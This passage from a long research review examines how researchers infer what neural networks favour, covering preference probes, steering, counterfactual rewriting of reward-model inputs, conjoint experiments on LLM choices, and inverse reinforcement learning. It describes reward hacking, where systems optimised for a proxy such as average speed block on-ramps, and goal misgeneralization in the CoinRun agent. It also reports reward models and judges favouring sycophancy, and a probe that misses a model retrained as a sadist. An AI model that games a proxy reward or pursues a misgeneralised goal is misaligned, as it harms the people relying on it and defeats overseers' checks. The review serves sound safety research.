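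The same mistake had the opposite effect on a probe that classified one reply at a time. Its accuracy was only 21.75%, far worse than guessing. Most test replies had a partner in the training set with nearly the same text and the opposite label, and the probe tended to repeat the partner's label. Kirin had taken this low score as evidence that the model stores preference only as a comparison between replies. With the data split properly, the probe labelled 54.9% of replies correctly.

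The comparison could not have settled that question anyway. A linear probe on the difference between two replies computes

weights × (activations A − activations B) = weights × activations A − weights × activations B

which is the same as scoring each reply separately and subtracting. Kirin has withdrawn the claim.

A third error made the second version's figure for the linear probe, 56.5%, too low. The software cut off the ends of long conversations, and the two members of a pair differ only in the final reply. The probe therefore received identical inputs for 649 of the 8,000 test pairs, and Kirin had counted each tie as an error. The probe was right for 61.5% of the other pairs.

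The corrected probe still did better than picking the longer reply, which was right 51.8% of the time, so the activations do contain some information about people's preferences. Crowdworkers' choices are also hard to predict, and the regression on GPT-4's 23 labels got only about 71% of choices from this dataset right. But even a correctly measured accuracy of 95% would not have shown what Ouro favours, because the labels were people's choices, and a model can contain information about people's preferences without sharing them.

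### Does the network use the information?

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, looked for the parts of a language model that produce a probe's score and compared them with the parts that produce the model's next word. They broke the model's computations into *features*, learned components of which only a few are active for any given text. For each prompt, they listed the features that contributed to the probe's score and those that contributed to the next word. They then switched off the features that were on only one list, or on both. These are the results for the model Gemma-2-2B, where the average score was 102.5 for toxicity and 41.9 for truthfulness before any changes:

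| Features switched off | Toxicity score | Next word changed | Truthfulness score | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on the probe's list | −61.2 | 0% | −12.0 | 25% |
| Only on the next word's list | −0.7 | 100% | −0.03 | 100% |
| On both lists | −66.0 | 38% | −38.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that the probe's score and the generated text depend on largely separate features. The first two rows support this for toxicity. The third row makes the separation look less complete. Switching off the shared features reduced the toxicity score slightly more than switching off the features only on the probe's list, and it reduced the truthfulness score three times as much. In a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, switching off the features only on the probe's list did not change the truthfulness score.

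The experiment also tests only the next word. In one example, a report quotes a toxic message and the model continues with a harmless word such as "removed". The information that the message was toxic may not affect that word but could still affect the model's verdict a few sentences later. So the study is good evidence that a network can contain readable information with little effect on its immediate output, but weak evidence that the network never uses that information.

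Researchers can also test the probe's own direction. In *concept removal*, they delete the part of the activations that lies along this direction:

new activations = activations − (activations · *v*) × *v*

Here *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the output changes, it probably depended on something in that direction, possibly a correlated concept, since a probe's direction often contains more than its target. If the output doesn't change, the network may hold the same information elsewhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes cases in which other parts of a network compensate for a deleted one, so the output stays the same even though the network had been using the deleted part.

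In *steering*, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations instead:

new activations = activations + *c* × *v*

If the output then changes as expected, the direction is enough to influence it. That doesn't mean the network normally relies on the direction, because a large *c* can produce activations that never occur otherwise.

Steering can also change more than one concept at once. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences that varied in tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, and found features in two language models that each predicted mostly one of these concepts. They then steered the best feature for each concept and used probes on the final layer to see what had changed. On average, the side effects on unrelated concepts added up to more than the intended effect, though a typical side effect was smaller than the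 intended one. The study used simple artificial sentences and mostly tested features rather than probes, but it shows that steering a direction that predicts a single concept can still change others. If steering towards "honesty" changes a model's choices, the cause may therefore be another concept that the steering also changed.

### A probe trained on a model's own choices

Gilg and colleagues offer the best evidence so far that a probe can detect what a model favours. They avoided the main weakness of Kirin's study by training the probe on utilities fitted to the model's own choices between tasks. The tasks came from a pool of 6,000 that included real user requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. They then tested several less interesting explanations for the probe's success:

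| Test | Result | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Predict utilities of new tasks | Correlation of 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B | The probe memorised its training tasks |
| Predict utilities for a topic left out of training | 0.83 and 0.87 | The probe learned only which topics the model prefers |
| Train the same kind of probe on a separate text-encoding model | Less accurate for both models | A general description of the task is enough |
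| Keep the task and change the prompt, for example to "you adore cheese" | Changes in the probe's score correlated at about 0.95 with changes in choices | The probe detects only fixed properties of the task |
| Steer Gemma towards one task and away from the other | It chose the favoured task 99% of the time, compared with 1% when steered the opposite way | The direction is unrelated to how the model chooses |
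| Steer Gemma in a random direction | No effect | Any disturbance of the same size would do |

The comparison with the text encoder is not decisive. The encoder is a different model, so the result may only mean that Gemma's own description of a task predicts Gemma's choices better than another model's description does. Gilg and colleagues also note that the encoder's probe may capture some evaluation, since they trained it on the same utilities.

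The tests that change the prompt are more informative because the task stays the same. A probe could still pass the cheese test by detecting that the task matches something the prompt praises. To make this less likely, Gilg and colleagues used prompts with conflicting preferences, such as loving cheese but finding mathematics tedious, and set a mathematics problem about cheese as the task. The probe's changes still correlated with the model's at 0.88. In another test, they changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character was either fascinated or bored by a subject. The task about that subject had the largest change in score of 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. They acknowledge that instruction-following, or which task stands out in context, could still explain the results.

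Besides tracking preferences between tasks, the probe scored true statements higher than false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. Gilg and colleagues treat this as a sign that the probe generalises to a broader kind of evaluation. It could equally mean that the probe lacks discriminant validity, since a high score might mean either that the model favours a task or that the text is true.

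Steering worked well in Gemma but not in Qwen. The probe predicted utilities even better in Qwen, yet steering changed the probability of choosing a task by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. This was a small pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and Gilg and colleagues suggest that steering may work differently in Qwen, which processes each piece of text with only some of its parts. Still, the contrast shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee control over a model's choices. Even in Gemma, steering and prediction worked best at different layers.

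Deleting the probe's direction from Gemma's activations left 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged, even at the layer where steering was most effective. Gilg and colleagues think the model's preferences are spread over many directions, so it can choose without this one. This fits another of their results. After deleting the direction, they trained a new probe that predicted utilities for new tasks almost as well as the original, although it did much worse on unfamiliar topics.

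Deleting a random direction changed more choices than deleting the preference direction did, between about 3% and 25%. This would be surprising if the preference direction carried much of the information that Gemma normally uses. A random direction may happen to overlap with something important to how the model works in general. Together, the experiments show that the preference direction can control Gemma's choices, but not that Gemma needs it to make them.

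### Which values does the probe detect?

Gilg and colleagues trained their probe on the default assistant, with no persona in the prompt. They also applied it to Gemma with prompts describing characters such as a mathematician, a slacker and a villain who enjoys cruelty. The villain's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's utilities and +0.24 with the probe's scores. If the probe detected only what the assistant would like, the second correlation should have been similarly negative. Although weak, the positive correlation suggests that the probe partly detects what the current persona favours.

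In a related test, Gilg and colleagues compared the probe's scores for harmful and harmless replies on the same subjects. The harmful replies scored 4.52 points lower under the assistant persona and 1.15 points higher under the villain persona. The text encoder's probe scored them lower under both. The clean reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only with activations from the end of the model's reply. At the end of the user's request, and in Qwen, the gap shrank but didn't reverse.

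Steering also affected different personas differently. On open-ended questions, adding the direction made the villain's answers more evil but didn't make the assistant's answers evil. The direction seems closer to representing what the current character would prefer than to representing any particular value, such as kindness or cruelty.

That makes it misleading to call the probe's readings "the model's values" without mentioning the persona. Gilg and colleagues looked for signs that the assistant's preferences are the real ones and the others are an act, by checking whether probes trained on other personas were biased towards the assistant's preferences. The probes were biased mainly towards the persona they had been trained on, and no more towards the assistant than towards other personas. This doesn't rule out a single underlying set of preferences, but a researcher claiming that one exists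 would need other evidence. A more defensible claim is that Gemma has certain preferences when it acts as the default assistant.

Changing a model's persona by further training is a harder test, and the results are mixed. Gilg and colleagues applied a probe trained on an ordinary Llama model to 11 versions that other researchers had trained to have different characters. In every case, the probe's predictions matched the new version's preferences better than the original model's preferences did, although Gilg and colleagues chose the best of several layers for each character. They also trained Qwen to behave like a sadist. The probe from the original Qwen had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, while a new probe trained on the sadist reached 0.71, so the preferences were still readable, but not with the old probe. A developer who relied on the old probe to check whether training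 had changed what the model favours could therefore have missed a drastic change.

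## Can changing one concept at a time reveal what the output responds to?

To find out whether a reward model responds to politeness, a researcher can take a response, make it more polite without changing anything else, and compare the two scores. The *causal effect* of a concept is this difference averaged over many inputs:

causal effect = average of (output with the concept − output without it)

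The two versions of each input must differ only in that concept.

Comparing inputs that happen to have a concept with others that lack it gives a different number from changing only that concept. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) calls the first number the naive estimate. Suppose negative film reviews contain more typos than positive ones. The naive estimate for positive sentiment then includes the effect of having fewer typos, so a reward model that ignored sentiment could appear to favour positive reviews.

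Anyone can run a network on two versions of a text that differ in one concept, though writing the second version is hard. In this respect a network is easier to study than a patient, whom doctors can't observe both with and without a drug.

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o do the writing. They told it to change one attribute of a text, such as its sentiment or length, and nothing else. But GPT-4o also tends to correct typos, whatever the instruction. In one test the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which a reward model should ignore. These are the scores for one review:

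| Version | First words | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great" | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewritten to start with a consonant | "Great to see" | No | −5.6 |
| Rewritten again to start with a vowel | "It was great" | No | −5.6 |

If we compare the original with the first rewrite, the original's typos make it look as though starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. RATE instead compares the first rewrite with the second. Neither has typos, so RATE correctly finds no difference.

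For a text that originally has the attribute, the estimated effect is the reward for the second rewrite minus the reward for the first. For a text that lacks it, the order of subtraction is reversed. The average effect can differ between the two groups, since removing helpfulness from a good response may lower the reward more than adding it to a poor one raises it. Researchers therefore have to decide which average is relevant to their question.

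### When do the errors cancel?

The method relies on two assumptions. The first is that GPT-4o's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The second is that these changes have a separate, additive effect on the reward:

reward = effect of the attribute and of everything rewriting leaves alone + effect of everything rewriting may change by accident

When we subtract one rewrite's reward from the other's, the difference in the first term is the effect of the attribute. The second term has the same average for both rewrites, so it cancels on average. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is then correct on average and gets more precise with more texts. They present the assumptions as sufficient conditions, mainly to show that imperfect rewrites can work at all.

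An example from Reber and colleagues shows how the first assumption can fail. A response listed what a degree in criminal justice prepares people to do. To make the sentiment negative, GPT-4o changed the list to what the degree is "unable to" do, and the reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite made the sentiment positive again, and the reward returned to 0.109. RATE would count the whole difference of 0.070 as an effect of sentiment, although the negative version was also a worse answer to the question. Rewriting twice can't cancel this kind of error, because the second rewrite removes it from the positive version but not from the negative one. The example comes from HH-RLHF, which Reber and colleagues did not use for their main results on real reward models.

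The first assumption can also fail if errors build up across rewrites. If each rewrite makes a text slightly more polished, the second has an advantage over the first. This inflates the estimate for texts that began with the attribute and lowers it for the others. The two errors cancel in the overall average only if the groups are equally large.

To illustrate the second assumption, suppose a positive tone adds one point to the score of a clean review but nothing to the score of one full of typos. RATE compares two clean versions, so it would estimate a one-point effect even for originals full of typos.

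Checking the rewrites helps, but some errors will get through. *VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of language-model judges, allows for two kinds of error in rewrites that pass its checks. A rewrite meant to change only one irrelevant feature may also change the quality being judged or another irrelevant feature. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) call ideal counterfactual texts "intractable" and instead train reward models on a language model's approximations.

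### Tests with an expected answer

In the full test with vowels, Reber and colleagues added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. As they raised the share of misspelled words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates of the vowel's effect both moved further from zero, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

Their next test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, because its output should depend on a review's sentiment and hardly at all on its length. They picked about 9,000 film reviews in different mixtures, ranging from one where length and sentiment were unrelated to one where every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate of length's effect changed greatly with the mixture. The estimate from a single rewrite was much better, staying close to zero but drifting downwards as the correlation grew. RATE's estimate stayed near zero throughout.

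In a third test, the true effect was unknown. Reber and colleagues estimated the effect of helpfulness on a real reward model's scores while making helpful responses increasingly likely to be complex as well. The naive estimate rose with the correlation, while RATE's stayed nearly constant. This is good evidence that RATE is not picking up correlations in the dataset, but weaker evidence that it measures helpfulness, because its estimate would also stay constant if GPT-4o added the same irrelevant material every time it made a response more helpful. The vowel test is more convincing on this point because there is a clear reason to expect an effect of zero.

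### What do real reward models respond to?

Reber and colleagues then applied both methods to several leading reward models. The naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller for sentiment. The developers of one model had tried to remove several biases of an earlier model, including a preference for long responses. By RATE's estimate, they had reduced this preference less than the naive comparison suggested, and they may have introduced a penalty for complexity. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" often reported in reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons.

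*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a later study with the same double rewriting, gives some reason to doubt that. It used 100 pairs of responses for each of five features: length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs and the version with a list higher in 89.5%. The two studies don't strictly conflict, because RATE estimates the average change in score, while the later study counts how often the score rises. The 60% preference for length is also fairly mild.

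Even this mild preference may not be for length. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example pair, the short answer says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds jogging, cycling, a recommended 30 minutes a day and a remark about cortisol, so it also contains more information and more jargon. If GPT-4o adds such material when it lengthens a text and removes it when it shortens one, the double rewrite's estimate of the effect of length will include the effect of that material.

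Bharadwaj and colleagues also had people compare the same pairs, which makes the effects easier to interpret. The reward models strongly preferred lists, but people mostly made the same choices, so this preference isn't obviously a flaw. The reward models also preferred jargon and vagueness, and on more than half of those pairs their choice differed from the human majority's. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time and the reward models chose it at a similar rate, but language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

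Interventions can also test explanations proposed after reading the responses. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, asked GPT-4o why a reward model had scored one response above another. They then added each behaviour it named to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. The score rose after the addition in 46% to 50% of cases, depending on the reward model, and fell after the removal in 44% to 47%. Both happened in only 35% to 38%. The rewrites may have caused some of the failures, but the results suggest that a plausible explanation of a score can still be wrong.

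He and colleagues compared each rewrite with the original, so a general improvement from rewriting would make the first check too easy and the second too hard. Requiring a behaviour to pass both checks partly guards against this bias. When they trained smaller models on the outcomes of these checks, 38% to 48% of the models' explanations passed both.

### Edits by people, and texts built from scratch

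Before language models could edit text well, researchers paid people to do it. For *CEBaB*, Abraham et al. (2022) had crowdworkers edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing what each said about the food, service, ambiance or noise and leaving the rest alone. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five other workers labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits, the majority agreed that the intended aspect had changed as planned.

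Abraham and colleagues then trained the language model BERT to predict a review's star rating. The table shows how much the rating changed on average when an aspect went from negative to positive, both in BERT's predictions and in the ratings that people gave:

| Aspect | Change in BERT's rating (stars) | Change in people's rating (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
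| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

BERT ranked the aspects much as people did, but it responded more strongly to service and ambiance.

Abraham and colleagues used these pairs to test methods meant to explain a model without editing its inputs. Most did worse than a simple baseline, which predicts the effect of an edit by finding another real review with the desired labels and comparing the model's outputs on the two reviews. A logistic regression that predicted BERT's output from the four aspects was one of the few methods to match the baseline on any measure. This is a concept regression, so the result is some direct evidence that the method can estimate causal effects. But restaurant reviews are a favourable case, because four aspects cover most of what determines a rating. It is much harder to list everything that matters in a chess position or a response to an open question.

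Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object in *LIBERTy* that human edits are a poor standard, because a language model can score well by imitating how people edit. They built texts from explicit causal models instead. In one dataset of personal statements from job applicants, equations specify how gender influences education and work experience. GPT-4o wrote each statement from the resulting values, a template and some details about a fictional author. To create a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues changed one value, recalculated everything that depends on it, and had GPT-4o write the statement again with the same template and author details.

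Against this standard, effects estimated by having a language model edit the text had an average error of 0.55, where 0 is perfect. The best matching method, which looks for similar existing texts with the desired value of the concept, had an error of 0.34. Earlier research with Abraham and colleagues' reviews had found that editing was more accurate than matching.

The comparison is a useful warning, but it puts rewriting at a slight disadvantage. The best matching method relied on a network trained on texts from the same generator, while the editor had to guess how a change in one concept would affect the others. In a smaller comparison on the personal statements, letting the editor change the concepts that depend on the edited one didn't help. The error was 0.57, compared with 0.54 when the editor had to keep all other concepts fixed. Toker and colleagues also measured errors on individual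 texts and used single rewrites, so their results don't show how well RATE estimates an average.

### Varying several attributes at random

Researchers who can assemble the inputs themselves can run a *conjoint experiment* instead of rewriting existing inputs. They describe each option by a list of attributes and set every attribute at random. They usually report the *average marginal component effect*, which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines as the average change in the probability of choosing an option when one attribute changes level and the others stay fixed, taken over the distribution of those other attributes.

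Randomising the attributes removes two of the main problems with concept regression. The attributes are uncorrelated by design, so their coefficients are easy to separate, and no omitted property of the options can be systematically related to the attributes. A regression on such data therefore estimates their causal effects.

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, used this design to study how 12 language models recommend hotels. Each model made 3,024 choices among five invented hotels. These are the average effects on a hotel's chance of being recommended:

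| Attribute | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Top guest rating | +31.6 |
| High price | −30.0 |
| Environmental certificate | +11.6 |
| Many reviews | +8.3 |
| Part of a chain | −1.8 |
| Management replies to reviews | +0.1 |

Baig and colleagues also randomised the order of the hotels, so they could measure the effect of list position instead of letting it distort their results. On average, listing a hotel first had about the same effect as lowering its price by $12 per night. The reasons models gave for their choices had rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.85 with the measured effects. The models acted on list position and the number of reviews without mentioning them, and mentioned brands more often than their tiny effect justified.

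Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, ran a similar experiment on a mock shopping site with eight products in a grid. They randomised the products' positions and labels such as "Sponsored", and slightly altered prices, ratings and review counts. All three models they studied favoured the top row, but the models differed on columns. GPT-4.1 was about three times as likely to choose a product in the first column as an identical one in the fourth, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle columns. The preferred row switched from bottom to top between a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash and its official release, so a measured effect may hold for only one version of a model.

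The same design works for moral choices. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) presented language models with up to 10,000 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including age, species and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The study then compared how each factor affected each model's choices with how it affected people's.

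Conjoint experiments are less useful for ordinary text. A researcher can assign a hotel a random price, but can't change an essay's clarity without rewriting it. Randomization can also produce implausible combinations, such as a superb hotel at a very low price, and the average effect includes the model's responses to these. Allouah and colleagues kept their changes to prices and ratings small partly to avoid distorting the choice of products.

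### Concepts that can't change alone

Some concepts can't be changed separately because the rules of the situation link them. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a pinned queen in chess. Suppose White's rook attacks Black's queen, and Black's king stands behind it on the same line. To study how the evaluation depends on White's ability to capture the queen, we might move the queen off the line, but this would put Black in check. Removing the rook would avoid the check but change the material. No edit to the board changes only that concept, so McGrath and colleagues suggest changing the network's activations instead.

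In language, attributes are less tightly linked, but the links cause just as much trouble. *Text-Transport* (2023) distinguishes the *isolated* effect of an attribute, with all other attributes held fixed, from its *natural* effect, which includes the attributes that usually come with it. Optimistic texts nearly always express positive emotion, so it is hard to say what the isolated effect of optimism would mean. *Text-Transport* therefore estimates the natural effect, which is reasonable for predicting how readers will react to optimistic texts but doesn't show whether they react to the optimism or to the emotion. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) estimates the isolated effect from existing texts, but it has to approximate everything else in the text, which brings back the risk of omitted-variable bias.

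Other concepts can change in too many ways. A response can become more helpful by gaining a missing step, a warning, an example or a clearer order, and a reward model may respond differently to each. Reber and colleagues point out that the instruction "more helpful" produces different rewrites from "more helpful, providing additional relevant information or clarification". The instruction in effect defines the concept, so readers need to know it to interpret a reported effect of "helpfulness".

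Edited texts can also be unnatural. When GPT-4o had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, the final question was whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square". A reward model might give this a lower score simply because the wording is odd.

### Opposite effects behind one average

Suppose agreeing with the user raises a reward model's score by 1 point when the user is right and lowers it by 2 points when the user is wrong. If users are right 60% of the time, the average effect is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. The model appears to penalize agreement slightly, although agreement raises the score in most conversations. If users were right two thirds of the time, the average would be zero and agreement would seem to have no effect. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) notes the same problem in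 surveys of people, where the average effect of an attribute can have the opposite sign to the majority's preference.

Average effects also depend on what else varies in the experiment. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), which studied the shopping choices of 17 language models, found that price mattered far more when the products had equal ratings than when the ratings differed, so price had no single effect. A regression could represent this pattern with a term that multiplies price by the difference in ratings, but only if the researcher included that term.

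Averaging over models or types of traveller can hide differences in the same way. Baig and colleagues report that first place in the list is worth $12, but this is an average over 12 models, and for one of them the advantage was about ten times as large. The small penalty for chain hotels is also an average over three types of traveller. It was largest when the model was choosing for an environmentally conscious couple and disappeared when it was choosing for a business traveller.

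## Does knowing what the output responds to reveal the learned objective?

If a researcher measures every listed concept well, estimates the coefficients correctly, and confirms them by changing one concept at a time, they will know what the output responds to on inputs like those in the study. But a learned objective also covers other kinds of situations, where the inference can still go wrong in several ways.

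### A small term that optimisation makes large

Take a reward model whose output is

reward = x + 0.1z

where x is the accuracy of a response and z is a property nobody has listed, such as how often it repeats a reassuring phrase. Across ordinary responses, x and z are independent and each has a variance of 1. A regression on x alone gives it a coefficient of 1, which is exactly right, and an R² of 1 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.99.

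Now a developer trains a language model to get the highest reward it can. Suppose training can raise x only to 3, because accuracy has a limit, but can raise z to 100. The reward is then 3 + 10 = 13, and more than three quarters of it comes from the property that the regression left out. Training would even lower accuracy by one unit whenever doing so raised z by more than ten. Testing the regression on more ordinary responses would not have exposed the problem, because z hardly affects their reward.

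Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study the same problem from the developer's side. Developers often optimise a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the true aim. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under a *base policy*, some ordinary way of behaving. *Reward hacking* occurs when a system optimised for the proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, the true aim is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate when people drive normally. But self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

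The proxy correlated with the true reward in all five of their tasks, and optimising it freely made the true reward worse in all five (higher is better):

| Task | Base policy | Proxy optimised freely | Proxy optimised with a penalty for unusual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
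| Chatbot responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The last column shows the best of several penalties, each at its best strength, so a developer who can't observe the true reward would probably do worse. For the chatbot, the "true" reward was the score from a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that this model could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

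They also prove a limit on how bad the outcome can be. Applied to the reward model above, it reads:

gain in x ≥ (1 ÷ *r*) × (gain in reward − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations, *r* is the correlation between x and the reward (0.995 here), and χ² measures how far the new behaviour has moved from the base policy. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows quickly as once-rare responses become common. Suppose the developer doesn't train a new model but only generates several replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. If rewards follow a bell curve, the formula gives:

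| Replies to choose from | Average gain in reward | Guaranteed gain in x |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.69 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.02 |
| 4,096 | 3.6 | none |

Selecting from 4,096 replies may still improve accuracy, but an R² of 0.99 no longer guarantees that it will. Training can go much further than selection because it can produce replies that the original model would almost never have written.

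### Goals that coincide in training

A network can also learn an objective that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it elsewhere. The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Touching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. The training levels varied greatly, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the trained agent reached it reliably.

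The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, sometimes touching the coin on the way. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

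In the training levels, a regression on distance to the coin would have fitted the agent's behaviour as well as one on distance to the end of the level. A researcher who had listed only the coin would have seen an excellent fit and no sign of collinearity. Moving the coin distinguishes the two explanations, but only someone who suspects the alternative would think to try it.

Small changes in training made a large difference to what the agent learned. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. The variation in training situations is therefore useful evidence about a learned objective, and a regression on the outputs doesn't include it.

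In another of the original experiments, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. A correct estimate of its sensitivity to keys in training would have been the same whether it collected keys as a means of opening chests or as an end in itself.

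### What scores a situation and what acts in it

Many concept regressions explain a network that only assigns scores. The CoinRun agent shows why those scores may not match an agent's actions. Its *actor* chooses the moves, and its *critic* estimates how much reward will follow. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor.

The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, even though the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin had always been in training. A perfect explanation of the critic's output would therefore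 have led to the wrong prediction that the agent would stop there.

The gap is probably smaller in AlphaZero, because its search uses the value estimates to choose moves. Even so, McGrath and colleagues' regression weights describe how the network rates positions and don't directly describe the program's objective.

A reward model scores responses but doesn't act, so saying that it "values" length can only mean that it gives longer responses higher scores. A language model trained on those scores may learn something else, just as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right although it was correctly rewarded only for collecting coins.

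### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Researchers can also skip the scores and use *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from an agent's actions to a reward function that would explain them. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell described all the reward functions that make a given way of behaving optimal. The main difficulty they identified is that there are many such functions. A reward of zero for everything is always one of them, because every behaviour then earns the same reward.

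The alternatives can look very different. Suppose a mouse moves along a corridor from a start square to a middle square to some cheese, which ends the episode. A reward one step later counts for 90% as much. These two reward functions lead to the same behaviour:

| Move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 4.5 |
| Middle to cheese | 1 | −4 |
| Middle back to start | 0 | −5 |
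| Staying in the middle | 0 | −0.5 |
| Staying at the start | 0 | 0 |

Going straight to the cheese is the best plan under both reward functions. It is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the first and 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 under the second. But someone who saw only the second would conclude that the mouse likes the middle square and dislikes cheese.

*Potential shaping* turns the first function into the second. We give every square a number (here 5 for the middle and 0 for the others), then add 0.9 times the number of the square the mouse enters and subtract the number of the square it leaves. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which changes of this kind can't be detected from different sorts of data. Potential shaping is fairly harmless, because it leaves the best behaviour the same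 in every environment. It affects what we say about the mouse's likes and dislikes without changing what we should expect the mouse to do.

A second kind of ambiguity does affect predictions. Suppose pressing a button leads to room A or room B with equal probability. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for either room has the same reason to press it as an agent that gets 10 for room A and −8 for room B, since both get 1 on average. If someone rewires the button so that it always leads to room B, the first agent should keep pressing and the second should stop. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the consequences of actions change, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly could imply almost anything about the new behaviour. The result assumes that rewards can depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself.

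Observing the agent in more than one environment helps, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that, for agents that act somewhat randomly in a specific way, behaviour in sufficiently different environments can identify the reward function, but only if one knows how the agent turns rewards into actions.

### Preferences or mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. Observers see only the actions, and any reward function can explain any behaviour given a suitable planner. For example, a chess program that wins every game may have a reward for winning and a planner that chooses good moves, or a reward for losing and a planner that chooses the worst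 possible moves for getting that reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes very little extra code, so the explanation that the chess program's objective is to lose is almost as simple as the explanation that its objective is to win. Some absurd explanations are even simpler, such as one in which the agent has no preferences and its planner just produces the observed behaviour. A realistic account of a person's aims and biases is much longer. The argument is not fully formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and the result fails in languages contrived to favour the right answer.

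Observing the agent in more environments doesn't remove this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake, and that people already share many such assumptions when they judge each other irrational.

The chess program that wants to lose is an implausible example, but milder versions of the problem do occur. The CoinRun agent may run past the coin because it isn't pursuing coins, or because it fails to recognise a coin that isn't next to a wall. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions the second possibility. Both explanations fit the original test, but they might predict different behaviour if the coin were easier to recognise.

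Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about human behaviour, but researchers know much more about a network than about a person. They usually know what the network was rewarded for, and they can examine its activations. This makes some explanations far more plausible than others, although a researcher who finds a representation of the coin still has to determine whether the network uses it as a goal or as information.

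### Can researchers recover an objective they planted?

One way to test these methods is to train a model to have a known preference and see whether the methods find it. AI researchers call such models *model organisms*.

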